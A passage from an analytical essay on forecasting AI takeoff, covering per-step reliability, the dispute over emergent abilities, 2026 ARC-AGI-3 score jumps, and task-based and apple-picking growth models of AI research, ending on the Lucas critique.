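Ord borrows a term from physics for this. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole contained a singularity at the hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates he had used. They call this a coordinate singularity, as opposed to the essential singularity at the centre, which no change of coordinates removes. An infinite time between failures is also a coordinate singularity. It also would not obviously set off an intelligence explosion, because the AI's time between mistakes would become infinite, not its research speed.

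Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make AIs built with current methods good at every kind of intellectual work. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off on problems without such a check. So a growth model could correctly predict an explosion in efficiency that still left AIs worse than people at work a computer can't check.

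### Small gains in reliability and long tasks

Progress can look sudden even without a singularity. Many tasks require every step in a series to go right. If an AI gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Steps per failure | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
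|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In each row, the AI makes a tenth as many mistakes as in the row above, so someone who tracks the number of steps per failure sees steady exponential progress. Someone who tracks reliability per step sees a gain of nine percentage points and then one of less than a single point, and might think that progress has nearly stopped. A customer with hundred-step tasks sees the AI go from never working to working more often than not, somewhere between the second and third rows. A customer with thousand-step tasks sees little improvement until the last row.

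The calculation ignores the possibility of fixing mistakes. People often do this, and an AI may learn to do it too. If an AI that is 99% reliable on each step notices and repairs half of its errors, its effective reliability is 99.5%, and its success rate on a hundred-step task rises from 37% to 61%. Tests of single steps therefore understate the value of being able to spot one's own errors.

Mistakes may also not be independent. An average success rate of 99% per step could mean that the AI has a 1% chance of failing at each step, or that it can't do one in every hundred steps at all. In the second case, it fails every hundred-step task that includes such a step until it gains the missing ability, however reliable it becomes at the other 99. The two cases can produce identical scores on a test of single steps, but only the second clearly involves a qualitative change in performance.

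### The dispute over emergent abilities

Much the same arithmetic was central to an argument about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes and described some abilities as emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and they appear abruptly past a certain size or amount of compute. They tested models with few-shot prompting, which means showing a model a few worked examples and then asking it to do another, and counted an ability as emergent if models scored no better than chance up to some scale and well above chance after it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding tasks as examples of emergent abilities.

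BIG-Bench, a large collaborative benchmark, was an important early source of such results. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a literature survey, explains that if small models all score at chance level, forecasters cannot extrapolate from those scores to predict the jump.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps might be a mirage. They argued partly from the mathematics of measures such as exact match, which give a model no credit unless the entire answer is right. If a problem has a five-digit answer and four successively larger models get each digit right 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% of the time, their exact-match scores are 0.03%, 3%, 33% and 77%. On a graph, the first two models look unable to do the task, and the ability seems to appear suddenly in the third.

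For the empirical part, they took results that had looked like steps and replotted them with continuous measures, such as cross-entropy, which depends on how much probability a model gives to the correct answer. Most of the steps became smooth curves, across several families of models. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes, they allowed that some real discontinuities could exist and encouraged other researchers to look for them inside the models.

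Later researchers did find jumps that a change of metric does not remove. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of its main training. They reported that some abilities appear when the loss falls to a certain point, and that this threshold remains under continuous metrics. They therefore proposed to call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition is an improvement, but it only partly helps forecasters, who may be able to predict next year's loss quite well and still have no idea which abilities would appear at a slightly lower loss.

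*Evidence of Phase Transitions* tracked continuous quantities in the output of small language models, including average word length, vocabulary growth and statistical measures of the output's distribution. Several of these changed abruptly at the same point, which the paper takes as evidence of a reorganisation of the model. This result counts against the view that suddenness always comes from the metric. It is weaker evidence about the abilities forecasters care about, because a small model's vocabulary can change abruptly without the model becoming able to do a new kind of work.

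*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) rejects both positions. It compared models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that determine, for example, a network's starting values. As models grew, some seeds produced a sudden jump in performance and others produced a steady rise. Individual models tended either to learn a skill or to fail to learn it, with little in between, while the chance of success changed smoothly with scale.

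Suppose that 10% of training runs produce a model with some skill at one size, 50% at the next size and 90% at the largest. The average over many runs rises gradually. But a laboratory that trains only one model at each size will see repeated failures and then a sudden jump, at a size that depends partly on luck. A forecaster could at best give the probability that the next model will have the skill.

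The experiments used toy models and larger language models with some of their parameters reset, because nobody can afford to train a frontier model dozens of times. We don't yet know whether the largest models behave the same way. If they do, smooth metrics would not have made every breakthrough predictable, even in hindsight.

Researchers have not settled on either view, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested. I think Schaeffer and his colleagues explained a large share of the early examples but not the whole phenomenon.

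### When only the whole task counts

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. For users, the pass-or-fail measure is often the right one. One false step makes a mathematical proof invalid, and a bank moving its records to a new system gains little if only 99 of the 100 stages succeed. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* makes the related point that the dispute is partly about what a metric means for mastery of the task, not only about its mathematical form.

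A jump that disappears under another metric can still have sudden effects on people. If a firm will hand over a job only when the AI finishes it at least nine times in ten, then for hundred-step jobs it will keep its staff when the AI is 99% reliable per step, but may replace them when it reaches 99.9%.

A finer metric may warn forecasters of a jump before it happens, but they have to know in advance which smooth quantity to follow. Schaeffer and his colleagues chose theirs after the jumps had occurred. Forecasters must also know how many steps the task has and whether it includes any kind of step the AI can't do. And they need very precise measurements. Noise in a small test can easily hide the difference between 99% and 99.5% success per step, but on a hundred-step task that difference raises the chance of completing the whole task from 37% to 61%.

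In many other jobs, partial success is valuable. A translator can correct a draft in which 90 out of 100 sentences are right, and raising that to 99 saves her most of the remaining corrections. Progress is then gradual for her on almost any measure, and would become sudden only if her clients decided to do without her.

### The average and the particular in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index was close to its trend in 2026. Epoch AI gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150, and gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 since September 2024. At either rate, the index rises seven or eight points in six months, roughly what Cunningham and colleagues expect from tripling effective compute.

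Scores on ARC-AGI-3 followed a very different pattern over the last six months of that period. The benchmark, made by the non-profit foundation ARC Prize, consists of abstract, turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to ARC Prize's paper on it. Newer models did no better at first. In *Gap between human frontier models*, the blogger ddxgz relayed scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, although both had improved on many other benchmarks.

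Scores then rose sharply. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which appeared in July. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. All three scores used the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported in December that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% with the same harness.

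This leap may also depend on the scale. An ARC-AGI-3 score reflects how efficiently the AI plays as well as whether it wins, so it is not strictly a probability. Treating it as one still allows a rough comparison with the chess example.

| Model | Score on the standard harness | Gain in percentage points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.3 | 17 |
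| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 22.4 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32.5 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 18.5 | 2.6 |

Astra made the biggest advance in percentage points, but GPT-5.6 Sol made the biggest advance in odds, even though it scored only 7.8%. Which model made the breakthrough therefore depends on the scale, but there was a breakthrough either way, because the odds rose more than 300-fold between March and September. A chess program would have to gain about 1,000 Elo points to match that increase.

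It is harder to say how much of the change is due to the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol in July with two settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old material when its memory filled up. With them, the same model scored three times as high. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that its official scores use one standard setup so that comparisons between companies are fair.

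Astra's results have the same ambiguity. On the standard harness it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum, and with a harness that preserves its reasoning between moves it scored 99.9%. A change of harness can even reverse the ranking of models, which no change of scale can do. In Faisal's figures for the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. In ARC Prize's general results table, which seems to use each model's best setup, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100% to 97.72%.

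Some evidence suggests that the models' abilities really did change. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to better reasoning, and the model solved five games that no AI had solved before, four of them at least as well as people do. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote them down in its own shorthand and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still warns against reading too much into these results. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation thinks closed, predictable puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

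An index can stay on trend while individual abilities jump because it combines many scores. If fifty abilities each go from 0 to 100 in a single month, one ability per month, their average rises by a steady two points a month for more than four years. Epoch AI's method is more complicated than a plain average, but combining many benchmarks smooths out the jumps in much the same way.

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores does not show that most abilities arrive suddenly, because the benchmark is a hand-picked example. Its designers looked for games that people could solve and AIs could not, so scores started near zero and could only rise. Companies also had a strong incentive to work on a famous test that their models were failing. Anyone who looks through dozens of benchmarks will find a few whose scores have just jumped.

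But the case isn't unique. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, where Fable 5.1 had scored 27.6% about ten weeks earlier. On a coding benchmark the same update raised the score from 56.3% to 69.9%. In terms of odds, the robot score improved almost fivefold and the coding score less than twofold. (A company announcing a new model has an incentive to publicise its largest gains, so this example is hand-picked too.)

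Scores on one test also don't reliably predict scores on the next test in the same series. ARC Prize's table lists Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 91.3%. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%, while Argon scored 97.46%, or 49.8% on the standard harness in Faisal's report. The ARC-AGI-2 results alone would have suggested a much smaller gap.

In March 2026, a forecaster could have extended the trend in Epoch's index and been about right for September. That forecast would have been almost no help in predicting ARC-AGI-3 scores, and the first few of those scores would have misled her because they showed no upward trend. With enough past data, she might have predicted how many benchmarks would jump in the following six months but not which ones, much as a life insurer can predict how many policyholders will die in a year but not who they will be.

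This is fine for forecasting takeoff as long as the speed of AI research depends on many abilities that can make up for one another. If it depends on one ability, such as choosing which experiments to run, a growth model fitted to the average could be accurate for years without predicting when that ability will arrive, or whether it will. A high average doesn't guarantee that a model has such an ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

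## Whether many weaker AIs can replace a better one

A missing ability matters less if running more AIs can make up for it. In most growth models of AI research, enough AIs that choose experiments badly could replace one that chooses them well. This assumption allows a modeller to forecast research progress from the amount of AI labour alone.

### One total for all research

The premise enters Jones's equation through L, which is a single number, so the modeller has to weight researchers by productivity and add them up. In the equation, a thousand researchers who are each a thousandth as productive as another person have the same effect on progress as that person, regardless of what any of them is unable to do.

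Tadepalli illustrates the problem with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If everyone's research effort can be added into a single total, then enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible. A large class could run more experiments than Radford, but if none of the students could have thought of his best projects, doubling the class would not help. If one of them did have the idea, the others might not recognise that it was good.

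The exponent λ, which allows for duplicated work, does not solve this problem. Suppose Radford is a thousand times as productive as one student, and the output of a group of students rises only with the 0.6 power of its size. It then takes 100,000 students to match him instead of 1,000, but the model still implies that some number of students would be enough.

Many weaker AIs can replace a better one in some kinds of research. Suppose the task is to find a setting that makes a program run faster, anyone can check a proposal by running the program, and a weak AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proposing a good setting. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% with a thousand independent attempts and 95% with three thousand. More attempts would not help if the weak AI had no chance of success, and they would help much less if nobody could tell which attempt had succeeded. Copies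 of one AI may also repeat each other's mistakes, which would make the chance of success lower than these figures.

Ord's view is that growth models based on efficiency give a lower bound on what might happen. This is reasonable for models that begin with AIs that do research as well as people. But if the AIs still can't do some of the work, extra copies may add less progress than such a model predicts, and real progress could be slower than the supposed lower bound.

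### Tasks that hold up the rest

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models production as many tasks, with machines taking over more of them over time. The tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one makes up only partly for a shortage of another. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this "weak link" production because the scarcest tasks limit total output.

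For example, suppose a research project takes five weeks of coding and five weeks of deciding what to test and what the results mean. If an AI does the coding instantly, the project takes five weeks instead of ten. A second AI that also codes instantly saves no more time, because the remaining five weeks are all spent on those decisions.

The economist William Baumol described the same effect in whole economies in 1967. Farms and factories became much more productive, their products became cheap, and their share of the economy shrank. Sectors that improved slowly, including many services, took up a growing share. Growth therefore came to depend less on what people had learned to do well than on what Aghion and colleagues call "essential and yet hard to improve".

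They also found that near-complete automation does not necessarily lead to explosive growth. In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so the share left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Output grows at a steady exponential rate, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks they do are indispensable and expensive. The example concerns goods and services, but the authors noted that the same bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas.

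Two recent papers apply the argument to current AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that economic growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much automation has contributed to growth in key sectors of the American economy. They find that machine productivity within individual tasks grew at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity. On this account, automating a task adds to growth mainly because a machine that keeps improving quickly replaces people who improve slowly. These preliminary estimates suggest that a forecaster needs to know both how many tasks machines can do and how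 fast the machines get better at them.

### Tadepalli's two kinds of progress

In October 2026, Tadepalli built a model of AI research based on that distinction. He keeps Jones's equation but replaces the single total of research effort with many complementary tasks.

AI can do a fraction α (alpha) of the tasks, called the automated share, and only people can do the rest. The laboratory has a fixed human staff, L, and a fixed stock of chips for running AIs. Multiplying the stock of chips by efficiency gives the amount of AI labour, X, measured in human researchers. On a task that AI can do, AI and human labour add up, so the old premise still holds within such a task, but not across tasks. A parameter σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, describes how far doing more of one task makes up for doing less of another. When σ is 0, the laboratory needs all tasks in fixed proportions, as in the ten-week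 project.

If the laboratory divides its people and chips in the best possible way, its total research is

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as AI labour is plentiful compared with the tasks it can do, or more exactly as long as α is below X/(L+X). In that case all the people work on tasks that AI can't do. If α is higher, there is not enough AI labour to cover all the tasks within its ability, so people help with those too, and total research is just L + X.

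The standard growth model adds AI labour (X) to human labour (L) in every case, so effective labour is always L + X. In Tadepalli's model, weaker AIs can replace better ones up to a point. If AI can do half the tasks, effective labour is exactly L + X until there is as much AI labour as human labour. After that, additional copies are worth less and less.

The formula has a ceiling. As X becomes unlimited, the tasks AI can do stop holding anything up, and total research approaches

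L (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which makes the exponent about 2.56. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited compute yields at most about 5.9 times (2^2.56) as much research as the human staff would do alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times (10^2.56). The table shows how total research approaches these limits.

| AI labour, in multiples of the human staff | Research if effort is one total | Research if AI can do half the tasks | Research if AI can do 90% of the tasks |
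|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 101 | 5.5 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 5.8 | 207 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 |

A laboratory whose AI can do half the tasks gains almost nothing by increasing its AI labour from a hundred times its human staff to a thousand times. It would gain far more from an AI that could do 90% of the tasks, even if that AI needed so much computing power that the laboratory's chips could run only a tenth as much of it. Jones's equation raises research to the power λ, so when λ is below 1, progress speeds up by less than research does. With λ at 0.6, as in the earlier worked example, 5.9 times the research makes progress about 2.9 times as fast, and 370 times the research makes it about 35 times as fast.

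The ceiling depends very strongly on σ.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 | 760,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 | 580 billion |

All these values of σ lie within the range Tadepalli considers plausible. The last tenth of the work is a severe bottleneck at the left of the table, but it would hardly matter at the right, because other limits would surely stop progress first. If σ were 1 or more, there would be no ceiling. Tadepalli acknowledges that nobody has estimated σ for AI research. His 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation, and such models draw on evidence about capital and labour in the economy as a whole. The closest thing to direct evidence is Whitfill and Wu's study of research compute and labour. It estimated the elasticity of substitution between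 them at 2.58 when counting all research compute and about zero when counting frontier-scale experiments. Those estimates concern compute for training and experiments, so they bear on σ only indirectly.

### Why an explosion needs both

So far the automated share has been constant. In the full model, better technology raises both the share and efficiency. When the level of technology, A, rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% (eta) and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ% (mu). Tadepalli then asks whether progress would keep accelerating with chips and staff fixed. It does if two quantities are both above 1:

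efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

Efficiency returns are essentially the returns to software, r, applied to the cost of running AIs. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles each time cumulative research doubles. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether growth speeds up or slows down.

If efficiency improves quickly but AI takes over new tasks slowly, the laboratory's AI labour soon becomes enormous. Total research rises until it nears the ceiling, and then can grow only as fast as the ceiling does, because people still have to do the remaining tasks.

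A less familiar limit applies in the opposite case, where AI learns to do more and more tasks but never needs less compute to run. The same chips must then cover more tasks, so each task gets less AI labour. If the chips can supply AI labour equal to ten times the human staff, research can never exceed 11 times what the people could do alone, even if AI can do every task. Efficiency gains provide additional researchers, as population growth does in Jones's account of the twentieth century.

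In this model, AI never does every task, but an explosion is still possible, depending on how quickly the human share of tasks shrinks. Tadepalli sees this as an advantage because forecasters can try to measure the speed of automation now, whereas models of fully automated research depend on conditions that no laboratory has reached.

The two conditions concern the long run, so a large temporary burst would still be possible if they weren't met. If the automated share stayed at 90% permanently, there could be no lasting explosion, but cheaper AI could still raise research towards 370 times the human-only amount. The mathematical difference between a burst and an explosion might matter very little to people living through that period.

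### What recent data imply

Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns is the r of 1.07 already described, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He based it on four estimates of efficiency progress, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running open models and a sixth to each of the others. Three of the four agree fairly well, but the fourth is far lower, at about 9% a year, because it counts only training improvements that work equally well at any scale. Removing this disputed estimate and dividing its weight between the other two training estimates would raise r to about 1.24, much further from 1.

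Capability returns were harder to estimate because no public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how automated each is, but according to Tadepalli it published only totals. Tadepalli used time horizons instead. He assumed that a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes a skilled person, and that an AI can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. The automated share is then the fraction of all working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

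This requires data on how fast the horizon grows and how task lengths are distributed. According to METR's measurements, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributed 46% of that growth to software and the rest to increases in training compute, which a software intelligence explosion would not have. He estimated the distribution of task lengths from 96 tasks in METR's suite that skilled people had completed while being timed. He found that, above four hours, about 40% of the working hours in tasks longer than a given length were in tasks more than twice that length. Each doubling of the horizon would therefore automate about 60% of the work that only people could do.

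With compute fixed, these figures imply that software progress would cut the human-only share by about two-thirds each year. If people had to do half the work in January, they would have to do about 16% of it the following January. The capability returns are estimated at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

The high central estimate rests on few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. When Tadepalli fitted the distribution from one hour upwards instead, the human-only share shrank less than half as fast for the same growth in the horizon. Either that change or setting σ to zero would lower the capability returns to about 1.4, and making both changes would lower them to about 0.5. So the claim that AI takes over tasks quickly enough holds under either pessimistic assumption alone, but not under both together.

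To combine the uncertainties, he drew 200,000 random sets of inputs from the ranges he considered plausible.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warned that the 49% is a proportion of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and that it assumes the model is correct, so it is not the probability of an explosion. He was more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Learning σ would remove only 2%, even though σ changes the ceiling so much, because the ceiling already rises fast enough in most draws.

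Tadepalli introduced tasks into the model because having more AIs can't always make up for lower ability. It is a little surprising, then, that he found the number of AIs might not keep up, though their ability probably would. But this finding depends on what he counts as efficiency.

### The premise inside each task

Tadepalli's model treats quality and cost as interchangeable within a task, so an AI that does something brilliantly is equivalent to one that does it adequately and very cheaply. If an AI that can already do a coding task starts writing better code, this is a gain in efficiency in the model, though in ordinary speech it would be a gain in capability. Tadepalli acknowledges that his criticism of the standard model still applies within a task, but he considers the assumption of interchangeability more acceptable for a single task than for AI research as a whole.

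This substitution is more acceptable for some tasks than for others. Several adequate programmers may well equal one excellent one at writing routine tests. But the problem of Radford and the students returns when the task is choosing a research direction. First-year students can name a direction and give reasons for it. If that counts as being able to do the task, then in the model, enough of them can replace Radford. Tadepalli could avoid this by treating "choose a direction as well as Radford" as a separate task, which the students can't do. The results would then depend on how finely the modeller divides up the work, a choice that no data settle.

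The model therefore leaves out AIs with better research taste than any human, which are central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Tadepalli acknowledges this limitation. Such an AI could be a qualitative change in performance, but in his equations it would be no different from a fall in the price of computing. His main measure of efficiency wouldn't detect it either, because that measure tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score on science questions.

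The same definition complicates his advice to regulators. He suggests that governments wanting to prevent an explosion could concentrate on efficiency, because in the model holding the efficiency returns at or below 1 is enough to prevent one. At his central estimate, this would mean lowering them by only about 6%. A regulator might try to do that by tracking the cost of reaching a given test score. But a laboratory could stay within a limit based on that measure while its AIs became much better at choosing experiments, which also counts as efficiency in the model.

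Measuring difficulty by length also misranks tasks that are short but hard. A senior researcher may need only ten minutes to see from a set of results that the whole approach is wrong, while cleaning a large dataset may take weeks. Ranking by length puts the ten-minute judgement among the first tasks AI takes over, though it may be among the last. If 5% of the work consisted of short judgements too difficult for AI, the automated share could never rise above 95%, however long the horizon became, and Tadepalli's method would not reveal this limit. Research would then be capped at about 2,200 times the human-only level at his central σ, or 20 times with tasks in fixed proportions.

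He also assumes that η and μ are constant, so that a given percentage gain in technology always has the same effect on efficiency and on the human-only share. This is a strong assumption, especially for the share. The last tasks to be automated might be much like the earlier ones, or they might be last because they resist the methods that worked on the others.

The model also leaves out the compute needed to train new AI models and carry out experiments. Its chips only run AI researchers, so Tadepalli describes the paper as a theory of how AI labour could contribute to an explosion, not a full account of compute. The omitted uses take a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other development runs used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%.

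Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right formula for combining people, AIs and experiments. The formula depends on how much intelligence adds to a researcher's output and on how people and AIs differ, and they think researchers understand neither well. They would instead measure directly how much total research effort rises when AI improves. This avoids assumptions about tasks, task lengths and σ. But the measured effect applies to the present mix of people and AI, and it could fall once the tasks AI does well no longer hold research back. Tadepalli's formula describes how the effect would change, but only if his assumptions hold.

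### Gains that AI cannot reach

The models described so far treat research as a flow of work in which the laboratory carries out the same range of tasks in each period, and weak AIs always remain somewhat useful. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead treats research as a stock of discoveries that people and AIs gradually use up. In the model, possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. People can reach any of them, but AI agents can reach only those below a certain height. Agents may find low apples that people have missed, but adding more agents doesn't help them reach the high ones.

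If h is the fraction of apples within the agents' reach, then

fraction left = h e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−h) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts of human and agent effort, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which humans and agents find the apples within their reach. Both groups reduce the number of low apples, but only humans reduce the number of high ones.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find those ten times as fast as people do. If a person picks about 10% of what is left each week, the two compare like this when each starts on an untouched tree:

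| Weeks of effort | Apples left by a human | Apples left by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 5 | 61% | 60% |
| 10 | 37% | 60% |

The agent is ahead for the first five weeks, but then it runs out of apples it can reach and the person overtakes it. Ten agents working for one week would also leave 60% of the apples, as would a million, so any number of agents is worth about five weeks of one person's time. Cunningham and Shetty note that one agent may be as good as one human even though two agents are not as good as two humans.

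This limit is stricter than Tadepalli's. He points out that Cunningham and Shetty treat AI labour as abundant, which in his terms means that the laboratory is always at its ceiling. But his ceiling applies to the speed of research, so an AI that could do half the tasks might make a laboratory almost six times as productive in every future year. In the apple model, progress jumps once when the laboratory picks everything a new generation of agents can reach, then returns to the rate at which people were already finding new ideas.

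The apple-picking model also implies that an accurate estimate of r from human research would be too high for AIs of limited ability. Cunningham and Shetty showed that, in suitable units, Jones's equation describes human apple-picking exactly, with constant returns to effort in percentage terms. In the same units, the returns to agents' effort keep falling as they exhaust the apples they can reach. The results differ because Jones's equation summarises all past discoveries in one number, while this model needs two, one for the low apples left and one for the high. Two equally efficient algorithms can therefore offer agents very different opportunities, if people have already made the simple improvements to one of them.

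Cunningham and Shetty's evidence comes mostly from well-studied optimisation problems. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, competitors had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Muon, an optimisation method contributed by a human, cut training time by 21%, and developers later adopted it for far larger models. Two improvements by AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, through changes such as replacing slow loops with faster library code. In another project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a training program over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they improved the program by 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

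The mathematician Terence Tao described a similar case. He said that people using AI had solved about fifty of the open problems posed by Paul Erdős, while about six hundred remained, and he expected a few more to be solved with the next big advance in models. From a loose reading of such evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that the agents of March 2026 could match between a week and a month of professional work on an optimisation problem.

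Some of their evidence is more favourable to agents. Google reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve agent had made an important part of the software that trains its Gemini models 23% faster, after expert engineers had presumably worked on it for some time. Cunningham and Shetty can count this as a low apple that people had overlooked. But they define a low apple as any improvement that an agent can make, so hardly any discovery by an agent could contradict their model. To predict what agents will find, a forecaster would need to judge the height of an improvement before anyone tries to make it. All of these examples predate GPT-6 Astra and its successors, so they don't show how high current agents can reach. They are better evidence that returns to a given generation of agents fall off quickly.

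The model's simplifications could make it too pessimistic. It fixes the number of apples at the start, but in practice a deep discovery often creates easy work. After people invented Muon, for instance, someone had to tune its settings, and agents are good at that. Cunningham and Shetty accept that human discoveries can create work for agents. They also leave out how AI makes people faster. However, the model could be too optimistic in another respect, because they assume that progress depends only on thinking and so leave out the shortage of compute for experiments.

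Their model still allows for an explosion. In a second version, the apples are improvements to AI itself, and each harvest makes the next generation of agents taller. If an extra foot of height brings enough new apples to make the next generation 1.2 feet taller, the gains keep growing without human help. If it brings only 0.8 feet, the next gains shrink to 0.64 and 0.51 feet, and the total, including the first foot, approaches five feet. The outcome depends on how densely apples grow just above the agents' current reach, which can vary with height. Human discoveries such as Muon give forecasters some idea of this density up to the height people can reach, but there is no record above it.

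## Whether past growth can predict a change of regime

Growth modellers estimate how research responds to effort from periods in which people did most of the research. Some critics argue that these estimates cannot tell us much about a period in which AIs do it. The argument goes like this:

1. Parameters fitted to past data describe the relations that held while the data accumulated.
2. An AI takeoff would change those relations.
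3. So a good fit to past data gives no direct evidence about takeoff.

Almost everyone accepts that a growth model fitted to past data describes that period, but people disagree about how much a takeoff would change. If AIs took over research, the number of researchers would no longer depend on how many children people have, but ideas might still get harder to find at the old rate. In that case, a forecaster who had measured that rate would know something useful about the new regime, even without any data from it.

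### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas stated the argument in its general form in 1976. He applied it to the Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment in past data.

Suppose prices have risen by about 2% a year for decades, and everyone expects this to continue. In some years inflation is a point higher. Firms' prices then rise faster than the wages they agreed in advance, so they hire more people, and unemployment falls from 5% to 4.5%. An economist who studies thirty such years finds that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. She tells the central bank that it could cut unemployment to 3% by holding inflation at 6%, and the bank takes her advice. Within a few years workers expect 6% inflation and demand wage rises to match. Firms no longer gain by hiring more people, so unemployment returns to 5%, with inflation still at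 6%.

Her measurements were accurate, but they described people who expected 2% inflation. Unemployment still fell when inflation was higher than people expected. If she had modelled expectations, she could have foreseen the failure from the same thirty years of data. The Lucas critique is therefore a reason to model the causes of a trend, which economists call its microfoundations, rather than give up forecasting.

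Yudkowsky applied the critique to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2001 he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a graph of this trend continued at the same pace past the point where a cheap computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Chips improve because engineers work on them, and engineers who thought much faster should improve them faster. A mind that ran a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be strange if such a mind still needed the usual year and a half to design the next generation of chips.

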